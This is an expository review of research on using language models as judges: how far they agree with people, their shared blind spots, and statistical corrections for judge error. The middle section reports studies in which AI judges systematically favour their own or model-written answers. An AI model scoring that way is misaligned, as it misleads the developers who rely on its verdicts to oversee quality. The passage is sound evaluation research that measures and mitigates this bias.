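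The writers and 131 college-educated lay readers judged pairs of human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own passages. Three writers and five lay readers saw each pair, and the majority in each group determined that group's preference. The table gives the share of pairs in which each group preferred the human passage.

| | Trained writers | Lay readers |
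| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted AI: better writing | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Prompted AI: closer to the author's style | 72.0% | 52.7% |
| Fine-tuned AI: better writing | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Fine-tuned AI: closer to the author's style | 18.9% | 20.0% |

On the prompted passages, a judge that usually preferred the AI passage would look badly wrong if compared with the writers, but roughly acceptable if compared with the lay readers. After fine-tuning, the groups no longer differed significantly. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed clichés and overly ornate phrasing that the writers had used to recognise AI prose. Lay readers were close to evenly split on the prompted passages (44.0% and 52.7%), so the abstract's description of them as consistently preferring AI writing is too strong for those passages.

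The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay readers praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One asked of an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist famous for very long sentences, "Why are the sentences so unbearably long in Excerpt1?" The writers discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and whether the emotion was earned, and quoted particular lines more often. A rubric that rewards clarity would fit the lay readers' reasons but penalise a good imitation of Wallace.

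But the study also suggests that taste is not purely personal. The writers agreed fairly well on writing quality, with kappa between 0.41 and 0.67. Kappa among the lay readers was only 0.07 to 0.22, which leaves little shared standard for a judge to learn. Part of the writers' agreement may come from similar training, and novelists or magazine editors from elsewhere might agree among themselves on a different standard. A company that has chosen its panel of experts would still have a real target for its judge.

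### What copy-editors call slop

Experts agree much less when the question is vague. "Slop" is a popular word for low-quality text that seems machine-made. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 19 people in writing, journalism, linguistics, philosophy and language technology to define it, and turned the definitions into a guide with seven kinds of fault, including irrelevance, repetitive structure and poor tone. Three professional copy-editors then read the same 45 news articles and 10 short answers. They decided whether each text as a whole was slop, then marked the faulty passages.

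Each of the three pairs of editors agreed on the overall verdict about as often as chance would produce, with kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. Tone was one of the most common complaints, yet kappa for whether a text had a tone problem was 0.01. Kappa can look too low when one answer is much more common than the other, but a statistic less sensitive to this was still only 0.24 for tone.

The editors agreed more about where the faults were. In the news articles, 64 to 80% of the passages that one editor marked overlapped with passages that another had marked. This figure is not corrected for chance, and editors who mark a lot of text will overlap anyway. Texts with more marked passages were also more likely to be labelled "slop". The editors seem to have noticed many of the same problems but differed on how many a text could have before they called it slop. This gives developers a reason to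 collect marked passages along with pass/fail labels.

Shaib and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same guide, and its kappa with the editors on the overall verdict was 0.01. Because the editors disagreed so much with each other, that figure is almost no evidence about GPT-5. Its leniency is better evidence: it called 8% of texts slop, while the editors called about a third of them slop. Disagreement about which texts are bad doesn't explain why a judge finds so few bad ones. GPT-5 also did poorly at marking passages, where the editors had agreed best. People had marked fewer than a fifth of the characters it marked, although matching characters is a harder test than checking whether passages overlap.

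### Predicting where people disagree

LLM judges tend to disagree with people on the same texts that people disagree about among themselves. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested this with 13 models on texts that several people had sorted into categories. The researchers held out one person at a time, used the others' labels to decide whether each text was clear or ambiguous, and compared the models' labels with the held-out person's. In the studies with more reliable labels, average agreement was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. This is good evidence for the view, though sorting texts with a codebook involves less taste than choosing the better of two stories.

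If taste is divided, a judge could report the division instead of picking a side, for example by predicting that 60% of readers would find a reply warm and 40% cold. Models have not been very good at this. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers predicted disagreement less well than models trained on human preferences. Larger models and worked examples helped, but no more than fine-tuning a small model on thousands of human labels. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar weakness for emotions, where models captured people's labels but not the spread of opinion.

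Newer models can at least tell which questions are contentious. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three law-trained annotators answered 14 questions about each of 220 US Supreme Court opinions, such as whether the opinion follows the text of a law or its purpose. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.47. Every model tested, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, answered "hard to say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three differed. A developer could use these answers to help decide which outputs to send to a person. Predicting the size and direction of a split among readers, such as 60 to 40 for one answer, is harder.

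### Where experts do agree

One objection to this view is that experts agree on many outputs, and judges get some of those wrong too. One way to test this is to keep only the cases on which people agreed, as some tests of story judges do. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) groups outputs by how much people agreed on them. It uses three software datasets, in which people had rated summaries of code, descriptions of code changes, and the readability of code.

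On code summaries that all three raters scored identically for content coverage, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.52 to 0.68 with the raters' score. The same comparison for fluency gave 0.20 to 0.40. Disagreement among the raters cannot explain these low values, because the comparisons included only summaries on which they agreed.

LLM judges' apparent lead over humans on the most contested summaries can be explained by how those summaries were chosen. GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.41 to 0.45 with the middle human score for content, while the humans' agreement with one another was around zero. The researchers had picked the summaries because the raters disagreed on them, so agreement among the raters was bound to be low. To test the effect of this selection, He and colleagues put a human in the judge's place and chose contested summaries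 based on disagreement between the remaining two raters. That human had an even larger lead over the two raters than GPT-4-turbo did on the same summaries.

The same effect exaggerates the judges' failure on unanimous summaries. People score a perfect 1 there only because the researchers selected summaries on which the raters agreed, and a fourth person would sometimes have disagreed. The fairest comparison therefore uses all the outputs and measures how well each rater matches the median score of the others. On that measure, the three newer models did significantly worse than people on every quality in all three datasets. The gaps varied widely. When rating how well a description explained the reason for a change, people scored 0.78 and the models 0.60 to 0.64, but when rating how concise a summary of Java code was, people scored 0.56 and GPT-5.5 scored −0.01. The models used prompts written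 for older judges, so better prompts might narrow some of the gaps.

Some panels are consistent enough to rule out disagreement as the main explanation. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.97 on average. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that, on subjective rubrics, judges agree with each other about as much as people do, but their judgments differ substantially from people's, which scattered human opinion wouldn't explain either.

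## The view that judges share a blind spot

If scattered human opinion doesn't explain the whole gap, some of it must come from errors by the judges. People who hold this view argue that the judges tend to err in the same direction. Five LLM judges might all score the phone company's cheerful reply to the bereaved customer as warm and helpful. A developer might take their agreement as confirmation, when the models agree only because they learned the same habits. A sixth judge would then repeat the mistake, and tuning might not remove it.

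### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, a Microsoft Research study, covers 42 judges: 15 language models, and 27 variants that the researchers made from three of them by further training or by adding examples to the prompt. The main test used five of the 15 models on 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and everyday life, in eight Indian languages. Three people rated every answer on three rubrics. Task quality, which the researchers treat as checkable, is whether the answer does what the question requires. Linguistic acceptability is whether a native speaker would find the language grammatical and natural. The hallucination rubric is whether the answer contains unsupported content. The table gives the average correlation between two individual raters.

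| | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person | Last figure as a share of person with person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

Random error alone would not produce the low correlations between judges and people in the first two rows. If judges and people were all measuring the same quality with random error, the correlation between a judge and a person for linguistic acceptability would be about √(0.356 × 0.357), or 0.36, but it is 0.207. Dividing 0.207 by 0.36 gives 0.58, an estimate of the correlation between what the judges have in common and what the people have in common. The same calculation gives 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality. The judges seem to have a consistent standard for natural language,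 but it overlaps only partly with the people's.

Whether checkability explains the difference is less clear. Only one rubric counts as checkable, and whether an answer contains unsupported content sounds fairly checkable too. The five judges (GPT-4, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3) are also old, and models may process Odia or Marathi less well than English. Language clearly matters, since judges' agreement with each other exceeded their agreement with people by 0.227 in Bengali but by only 0.005 in Telugu.

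A second dataset, of health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, included a newer judge, GPT-5.5. When judges chose the better of two answers, kappa was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people. Noisy human labels could account for much of the gap. The dataset merges the labels of 15 people into one set, so nobody can work out how well those people agreed with each other.

The researchers give examples of what judges may be missing. In one, a woman who had given birth by caesarean six years earlier hoped for a normal delivery this time. The researchers think the judges favour medical completeness, such as a full account of the possible complications. People wanted the answer to reassure her first and then discuss the risks in proportion. The researchers hand-picked these examples and offer them only as illustrations.

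### Scores as arrows

The study describes the gap as an angle. Suppose people give three answers scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a judge gives the same answers 2, 0 and 1. Subtracting each rater's average of 1 leaves (1, 0, −1) for the people and (1, −1, 0) for the judge. Each list is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per answer. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is the sum of the products of their entries, divided by the product of their lengths:

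cos θ = (1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) + (−1) × 0) / (√2 × √2) = 1/2

The angle is therefore 60 degrees. The same calculation gives the correlation, r, so in general

cos θ = |r|

The vertical bars remove the sign, so a judge that ranked everything backwards would also have an angle of zero. With 1,182 answers, each arrow has 1,182 entries, but the formula is the same. Scores with the same ranking and relative gaps give an angle of 0 degrees, and unrelated scores give 90.

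A judge's scores leave a share of 1 − r² of the variation in people's scores unexplained. In the example, r is 0.5, so the judge leaves 1 − 0.25, or 75%, unexplained. A correlation that many developers would consider respectable can therefore leave most of the variation unexplained. On task quality, where r was 0.418, one judge left 83% unexplained.

On a single rubric, the angle is just another way to express the correlation, but it shows more clearly why averaging and rescaling have limits.

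For a fair comparison, the researchers held out one person at a time and measured both that person and each judge against the average of the other two. This avoids the advantage that the story-labelling judge had from being compared with a combined verdict. That advantage can be large. Against the average of all three people, the judges' correlation on task quality rises from 0.418 to 0.519, which would put them above the 0.474 between individual people.

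### Why more judges help only up to a point

Suppose each judge's score is the sum of three independent parts: the quality that people care about (Q), an error that all the judges share (B), and an error of its own (E). As with averaged experts, averaging k judges shrinks only the separate errors, whose variance falls from V_E to V_E / k. The correlation between the average and Q is

r_k = √(V_Q / (V_Q + V_B + V_E / k))

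If all three variances are 1, the correlation with Q is 0.58 for one judge, 0.67 for five, and 0.71 for an unlimited number. The last figure corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, which adding more judges with the same shared error could not reduce.

The measured angles follow this pattern. The table compares averages of judges with one held-out person, measuring each against the same two-person average. The researchers estimated the figure for unlimited judges by extending the trend from one to five judges.

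| | One judge | Two judges | Five judges | Unlimited judges | One person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 71.2° | 67.6° | 66.5° | 64.4° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 69.1° | 65.5° | 64.6° | 63.8° |
| Task quality | 60.7° | 55.5° | 51.2° | 50.0° | 56.4° |

Two judges together do better than one person on task quality, but no number of judges would match one person on linguistic acceptability or hallucinations, even though one person's quirks haven't been averaged out. This is good evidence of a shared error, but the predicted shortfalls are only 2.1 and 0.8 degrees, and they are extrapolated from five judges. Going from one judge to five closed about 70% of the gap on linguistic acceptability and about 80% on hallucinations, so the claim that adding judges doesn't help is too strong.

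The researchers also used a regression to weight the judges to best predict people's average scores. It still left 55% of the variation in task quality unexplained, and about 80% on the other two rubrics. No judge could predict all of this variation, because by the reliability formula given earlier, about 27% of the variation in a three-person average on task quality, and 37% on the others, is personal to the raters.

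Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap in errors directly. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Kohli converted this overlap into a number of effective votes:

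n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more similar judges could not raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On a second dataset, the majority vote did worse than the best judge (77.7% against 84.2%). More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven, so unanimity is a poor reason to skip a human check.

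Kohli's task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, involves little taste, and the judges, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer current. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shops, found that 21 judge configurations gave about 2.6 effective votes, which is similar to Kohli's count, but here the combined verdict beat every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. A developer who wants a second opinion should therefore try a different model family before a different prompt, but should not expect the new judge to be independent.

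### What training changed

Microsoft's researchers also tried to repair judges by fine-tuning three open models with 24 to 32 billion weights (Sarvam-M, Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse) on several thousand human ratings of health advice. One measure was the spread ratio, which is the standard deviation of the judge's scores (how far they typically lie from their average) divided by that of people's scores. Fine-tuning raised the average ratio from 0.32 to 1.07, so the judges' scores became slightly more spread out than people's. The average angle between the judges' scores and people's fell only from 87.7 to 87.1 degrees.

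The three-answer example shows how this can happen. A judge that scored the answers 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 would have a spread ratio of 0.1. Training might stretch those scores to 2, 0 and 1, raising the ratio to 1. The answers would look much more clearly separated, but the second and third would still be in the wrong order, and the angle to people's scores would still be 60 degrees. In the real models, at most 3.5% of the change in scores, measured as squared length, was towards people's scores. Most of the rest either stretched the original differences between scores or rearranged the scores in ways unrelated to people's.

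However, the angle is a fairly insensitive measure here, because the researchers combined four rubrics and reported the worst-matched direction, which is close to 90 degrees for nearly any judge. Each judge's angle also had an uncertainty interval about 6 degrees wide, ten times the change they were looking for. The plain correlation with people did improve, from 0.081 to 0.129, though it is still very low.

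Putting a few human-rated examples in the prompt worked at least as well as training. It raised Sarvam-M's correlation from 0.106 to 0.184, above GPT-5.5's 0.123, and further training barely improved the overall correlation. Stretching or shifting a trained judge's scores afterwards could not match it. The experiment covered only three small models and one set of merged labels, so it is weak evidence of what training could do for a frontier model with consistent expert labels. Rubrics learned from experts' examples give some reason for optimism there.

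### Shared training and self-preference

The most common explanation for shared errors is that companies train their models on much of the same text and then refine them in similar ways. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* suggests this but doesn't test it. In the health data, the two judges with the most similar scores came from different companies: a Qwen model from Alibaba and GPT-4o from OpenAI. Kohli cites a 2025 study of more than 350 language models in which, on some tests, models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time.

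Another possible cause is self-preference, in which a judge tends to score model-written text, especially its own, higher than humans do. It is hard to measure because a strong model may be right to prefer its own answer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove this problem by comparing answers of equal quality. Two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers that 20 other models gave to 100 prompts. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a 10-point scale. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equal one, with the pair shown in both orders. The researchers counted how often a model chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer in both orders when other models had written the pair.

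Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, a self-preference of 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%, a self-preference of −0.23. Altogether, eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear bias. Models that were better at recognising good answers were not reliably fairer.

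Part of the bias was fixable. For four models that favoured themselves, the researchers replaced overall scores with a choice between the two answers on each of five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and took the majority. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5%. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first did not reliably help. (The study's results for separate kinds of task are harder to trust. One Qwen model has a self-preference of 0.12 overall but more than 0.3 on each of the three kinds that make up 86% of the prompts.)

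Other studies disagree about how common the bias is. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight judges, including recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on medical questions and found that all eight favoured their own answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher, out of eight, than the other judges did. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, most judges also favoured answers from their own model family, even after the researchers allowed for human labels and the scores of unrelated judges. But Microsoft's researchers found no family favouritism in their health data. The first two studies measured the bias differently from Yang and colleagues, which probably explains some of the conflict.

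A preference for one's own answers poorly explains a shared blind spot, because if GPT favours GPT and Claude favours Claude, the two judges will disagree more. A preference for model-written text in general, like the one judges show for AI-written stories, could produce a shared error. Yang and colleagues could not have detected this preference, because models wrote all the answers in their study. Their standard of equal quality also came from two language models, although three human experts agreed with it on about 80% of deliberately difficult pairs.

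Length is a more plausible candidate for a shared blind spot. In *PRIMEAPE*, most of the 12 judges preferred the longer response more often than people did on nearly every measure. A shared preference for longer responses would affect judgments of subtlety in particular, because writers often achieve subtlety by leaving things out.

### Which qualities judges favour

Judges might fail to notice what people value, or they might notice it and give it too little weight. Microsoft's researchers could not tell which. *JudgeProfile*, from Meta, tried to separate the two by having 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, warmth and verbosity. The researchers then modelled each judge's overall choice from its attribute judgments:

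probability of choosing A = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is 1 if the judge finds more of that attribute in response A, −1 if it finds more in B, and 0 if it gives no consistent answer. Each w is the weight of that attribute, b allows for a general leaning towards A or B, and σ turns the total into a probability.

The main analysis left out two small models that often changed their answers when the order changed. All 19 remaining judges gave positive weight to a correct final answer and a sound strategy. On average they also gave large weights to meeting constraints, following instructions and expressing the right degree of confidence, and they penalised harmful responses. Their other priorities varied. Gemma 3 gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, Gemma 4 put following instructions above correctness, and a Mistral model gave its largest weight to formatting. The weights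 of any two judges had a correlation of 0.61 on average, so the judges had much in common but did not apply a single standard.

The researchers then kept each judge's 87 attribute judgments and changed only the weights, fitting them to the preference labels in each of 17 datasets. On held-out pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting beat fine-tuning for all four judges tested, although fine-tuning won for three of the four when it could use every label. These judgments evidently contained useful information that was missing from the judges' overall choices, which counts against the strongest version of the blind-spot view. Reweighting the attribute judgments can make a judge's scores correlate better with people's scores, which stretching a single score cannot do.

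The average gain falls to 4.0 points without RM-Bench, a dataset whose labels were easy to predict from style because it paired plain preferred responses with longer, heavily formatted rejected ones. Some of the labels also came from AI systems or benchmarks, so they don't all represent human taste. After reweighting, the judges still disagreed with the labels on 28% of pairs.

The evidence that judges agree on attributes is also weaker than the headline figure implies. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, but this counts only the roughly one-fifth of comparisons where neither judge's answer changed with the order of the responses. When the researchers used only each judge's first answer, judges agreed on attributes no more often than on overall winners (76.5% against 76.7%). Agreement also varied by attribute, as the earlier figures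 for harmfulness and factual accuracy showed. Judges agreed only 68.4% of the time on which response had the more original phrasing, an attribute closer to taste, where chance would give about 50%.

Judges can agree closely on an attribute and still assess it differently from people, and the study's human ratings cover too few cases to show whether this happens. If every judge took "Good news" in the phone company's reply as a sign of warmth, the study would count that as agreement about warmth.

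## The view that agreement holds only for outputs like those labelled

A shared blind spot barely lowers a judge's measured agreement if the labelled sample contains few outputs that expose it. People who hold this view argue that a judge's error rates depend on the sample as well as on the judge. Suppose the phone company's labelled sample had no letters about a death. The judge could agree with the experts on every output, and the company still wouldn't know whether the judge would pass the cheerful reply to the bereaved customer.

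The judge might well catch the mistake, because language models are trained on a great many condolence letters and don't need a labelled example of every error. But the company would be relying on the model's general ability, and the judge's agreement figure would be little evidence of that ability on letters about a death.

### Sensitivity is an average over failure modes

Suppose bad outputs fall into K failure modes. A judge's overall sensitivity is then

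sensitivity = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Each w is the share of bad outputs that belong to one mode, so the weights add up to 1. Each s is the share of that mode's outputs that the judge flags. Imagine that experts fail 20 of the phone company's replies: 12 give a wrong amount, 6 leave a question unanswered and 2 are cold. The judge catches every wrong amount and every unanswered question, but neither cold reply. Its sensitivity is

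0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90

Cheerful replies to bereaved customers have zero weight in the judge's measured sensitivity, which would be 0.90 whether the judge caught all of them or none.

Specificity is an average over the kinds of good output in the labelled sample. If every labelled reply is in English, a judge that wrongly flags good replies in Welsh can still have perfect specificity on that sample.

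### What can change after calibration

The proportions of known types of failure often change between versions. Suppose the developers fix most of the wrong amounts and unanswered questions. The next version produces ten bad replies, of which two give a wrong amount, two leave a question unanswered and six are cold. If the judge catches the first four but still misses every cold reply, its sensitivity is now 0.40, although the judge and the experts' standard are the same as before. This is likely when developers use the judge to find failures, because they fix only the ones it catches.

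A developer who knows the detection rate for each mode can recalculate the average with new weights. But the estimates for rare modes are usually poor. In the example, the judge missed both cold replies in the sample, yet a judge that catches 78% of cold replies would miss both about one time in twenty.

New kinds of output are harder to handle because they have no detection rate to reweight. When the company adds a feature, enters a new country or switches models, its assistant may start to fail in ways that nobody has labelled.

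The experts' standard can also change while the outputs stay the same. After some complaints, the company's expert might decide that a letter about a death should never contain an exclamation mark. Some replies that used to count as good are now bad, and the judge's old error rates describe a standard that nobody applies any more. The expert can fix this by relabelling the old sample. (Standards can even shift during a single round of grading, as criteria drift shows.)

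### Correcting the judge's totals

Developers often want only the total failure rate. The usual way to estimate it from an imperfect judge is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Lee and colleagues recommend. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

Let θ be the true share of bad outputs and p the share that the judge flags. The flags consist of bad outputs that the judge caught and good outputs that it flagged by mistake:

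p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the earlier example of 200 outputs, the judge flagged 4%, with a sensitivity of 0.20 and a specificity of 0.978. The corrected rate is 0.018 / 0.178, or about 10%, which matches the experts' rate.

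Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags good and bad outputs equally often. A small J magnifies every error in the other numbers. The example judge has a J of 0.18, so flagging 10 outputs instead of 8 in the next batch of 200 would raise the corrected rate from 10% to 16%.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the overall share of bad outputs changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. This lets a developer label a sample with extra failures in it and apply the error rates measured there to ordinary traffic. But the judge's sensitivity stays the same only if the mix of failures does, or if the judge catches every kind of failure equally well.

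Researchers routinely assume, on a large scale, that a judge's error rates stay the same outside the labelled sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. It measured the judge's sensitivity as 0.871 and its specificity as 0.968 on 164 labelled pairs, then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. The study lists this assumption among its limitations.

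### How the correction goes wrong

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on its labelled sample. In use, it scores 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are bad. Half of the bad outputs are of a new kind that the judge catches only 20% of the time.

| | Outputs | Share flagged | Number flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad, of a known kind | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| Bad, of the new kind | 50 | 20% | 10 |
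| Good | 900 | 5% | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |

The developer knows only that the judge flagged 10%, and calculates

θ = (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.85 = 5.9%

The true rate is 10%. The judge caught 55 of the 100 bad outputs, so its real sensitivity was 0.55, and putting that into the formula gives 0.05 / 0.50, or 10%. In this example the correction made the estimate worse. The uncorrected rate was exactly right because the judge's 45 misses happened to equal its 45 false alarms.

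A confidence interval would not have shown the developer the problem. Lee and colleagues derive an interval that accounts for chance in both the labelled sample and the new outputs, but they assume that the error rates are the same in both. More labels from the old sample would only narrow the interval around 5.9%.

A similar error can reverse a comparison between two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined the effect of measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another's. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 and 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5. Reusing error rates across the two models led to a confident conclusion that the less accurate one was better. In simulations, a large enough difference in J made the corrected comparison worse than the raw one.

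Fiedler therefore recommends that researchers report J separately for each model they evaluate, along with the difference in J and its confidence interval. This is good advice and would have exposed the biology problem, but it requires some of the labelling that reuse was meant to avoid. J is also an average over failure modes, so a judge can have the same J for two models while missing different failures in each.

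*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) extends its correction to let the judge's accuracy vary between groups of outputs. A developer could treat complaints, refunds and bereavements as separate groups, for instance, but someone has to think of those groups first.

### Failures that never appear in the sample

A failure that appears in none of 200 labelled outputs can still be common enough to matter. If a failure affects a share f of outputs, the probability that n randomly chosen outputs contain no case of it is (1 − f)ⁿ. For 200 outputs and a failure rate of 1.5%, that is 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. A developer who sees no cases in 200 random labels can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure affects less than about 1.5% of outputs. For a company that sends 100,000 replies a month, that could still mean up to about 1,500 failures a month.

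Setting the same probability to 5% and solving for n gives the number of labels needed to see a failure at least once with 95% probability:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f)

| Share of outputs with the failure | Chance that 200 random labels contain none | Random labels needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | less than 0.01% | 59 |
| 1% | 13% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 37% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 2,995 |

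A sample of 200 labels therefore usually reveals common failures but often misses rare ones. Whether that matters depends on the failure. Few companies would spend much to find a slightly stiff phrase in one reply out of 200, but a reply that sounds pleased about a death might be worth finding even if it occurs only once in 1,000 replies.

One case is also almost no evidence of how often the judge catches that failure. Husain and Shankar set a minimum of 30 failing outputs for a final test. If the failure occurs in 0.5% of outputs, finding 30 would take about 6,000 random labels. Even then, a judge that caught 27 of the 30 could have a true detection rate from about 74% to 97%.

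Once developers know about a failure, they can collect examples much more easily, by searching for letters that mention a death or by writing test cases. They can also choose a varied sample, which is more likely to include unusual failures than a random one of the same size, but doesn't show how common each failure is.

### Fresh random labels

Statisticians have a good reply to one part of this argument, the worry that old labels don't represent current outputs. Developers can label a random sample of current outputs. New failures then appear in the sample about as often as in use, so the estimated total accounts for them even if nobody has noticed that they are new.

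The judge is still useful here, because it can score thousands of outputs that nobody labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine a small set of labels with a large set of machine predictions. For a failure rate, the steps are:

1. Calculate the share of the unlabelled outputs that the judge flags.
2. On the labelled outputs, calculate how far the judge's flag rate is above or below the experts' failure rate.
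3. Subtract that difference from the judge's rate on the unlabelled outputs.

Suppose the 200 outputs in the earlier example were drawn at random from current traffic. The judge flagged 4% of them and the experts failed 10%, so the judge's rate was six points too low. If the judge flags 5% of another 10,000 outputs, the estimate is 5% plus those six points, or 11%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would give 16% from the same figures, because it divides by the judge's small J.

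In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared prediction-powered inference with Rogan-Gladen and proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise with large samples. Their analysis assumes that whether an output gets a label does not depend on its quality or the judge's verdict. A team that labels only complaints, or only outputs that the judge flagged, breaks this assumption. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the share of bad outputs in the labelled sample differs from the share in the traffic. Prediction-powered inference is therefore better for fresh random labels, while Rogan-Gladen is better for an old or deliberately unbalanced sample if the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

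A weak judge can make the basic method less precise than the labels alone. In the example, the experts' labels give a failure rate of 10%, plus or minus 4.2 percentage points. Adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts gives 11%, plus or minus 4.3. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the judge's verdicts by how informative they are. Here the weight would be about 0.4, giving an estimate of 10.4%, plus or minus 4.0, so the extra verdicts reduce the margin of error by only 0.2 points compared with the labels alone.

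### How many labels a judge can save

The gain is small because the judge's verdicts correlate weakly with the experts'. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that, if r is the correlation between the two sets of verdicts, no unbiased method can make a random set of labels worth more than

1 / (1 − r²)

times as many labels, however many outputs the judge scores. For the example judge, r is 0.27 and the limit is 1.08, so its verdicts make 200 labels worth at most 216. The alternative judge described earlier, which caught all 20 bad outputs but also flagged 20 good ones, had the same 90% agreement with the experts. Its correlation is 0.67, and its verdicts could make 200 labels worth 360.

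Dorner and colleagues then proved a more general limit. If the judge agrees with experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is correct, then r² is at most 0.5 and the judge can at most double the value of the labels.

The judge's errors are the bad outputs it misses plus the good outputs it flags, and the model's bad outputs are those the judge misses plus those it catches. If the judge makes at least as many errors as there are bad outputs, it must therefore flag at least as many good outputs as bad ones. At least half of its flags are then wrong, so they can't replace many expert labels.

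This limit is most severe for good products. If only 2% of an assistant's replies have a bad tone, a judge must disagree with the experts on fewer than 2% of replies to be more useful than doubling the number of expert labels. Few of the agreement figures for tone or style are close to the required level of more than 98%.

A better judge can save more labels. With prediction-powered inference, a judge that makes half as many errors as the model it evaluates could make each label as useful as up to four labels without the judge. Large savings are most likely on tasks where judging is much easier than doing, or when a strong model judges a weak one. In experiments with pass/fail scores on multiple-choice questions and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that a label was worth more than two only when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Dividing the outputs into groups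 before sampling rarely increased the savings much further.

Lee and colleagues found similarly modest results for the Rogan-Gladen correction. They tested seven judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, and for all seven, using people's labels directly gave a more precise estimate than using them to correct the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges to the point where the two methods are equally precise. GPT-4.1-mini passed that point on an easier set of comparisons.

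These limits apply to estimates of a total. A judge can still help a team decide which replies to read or block before a customer sees them.

### A correction from five labelled datasets

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tried to avoid labelling each new model's outputs. They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by school students, then had the same models judge all the feedback. People labelled the feedback from six of the models. Labelling the feedback from five of those models took about 200 hours.

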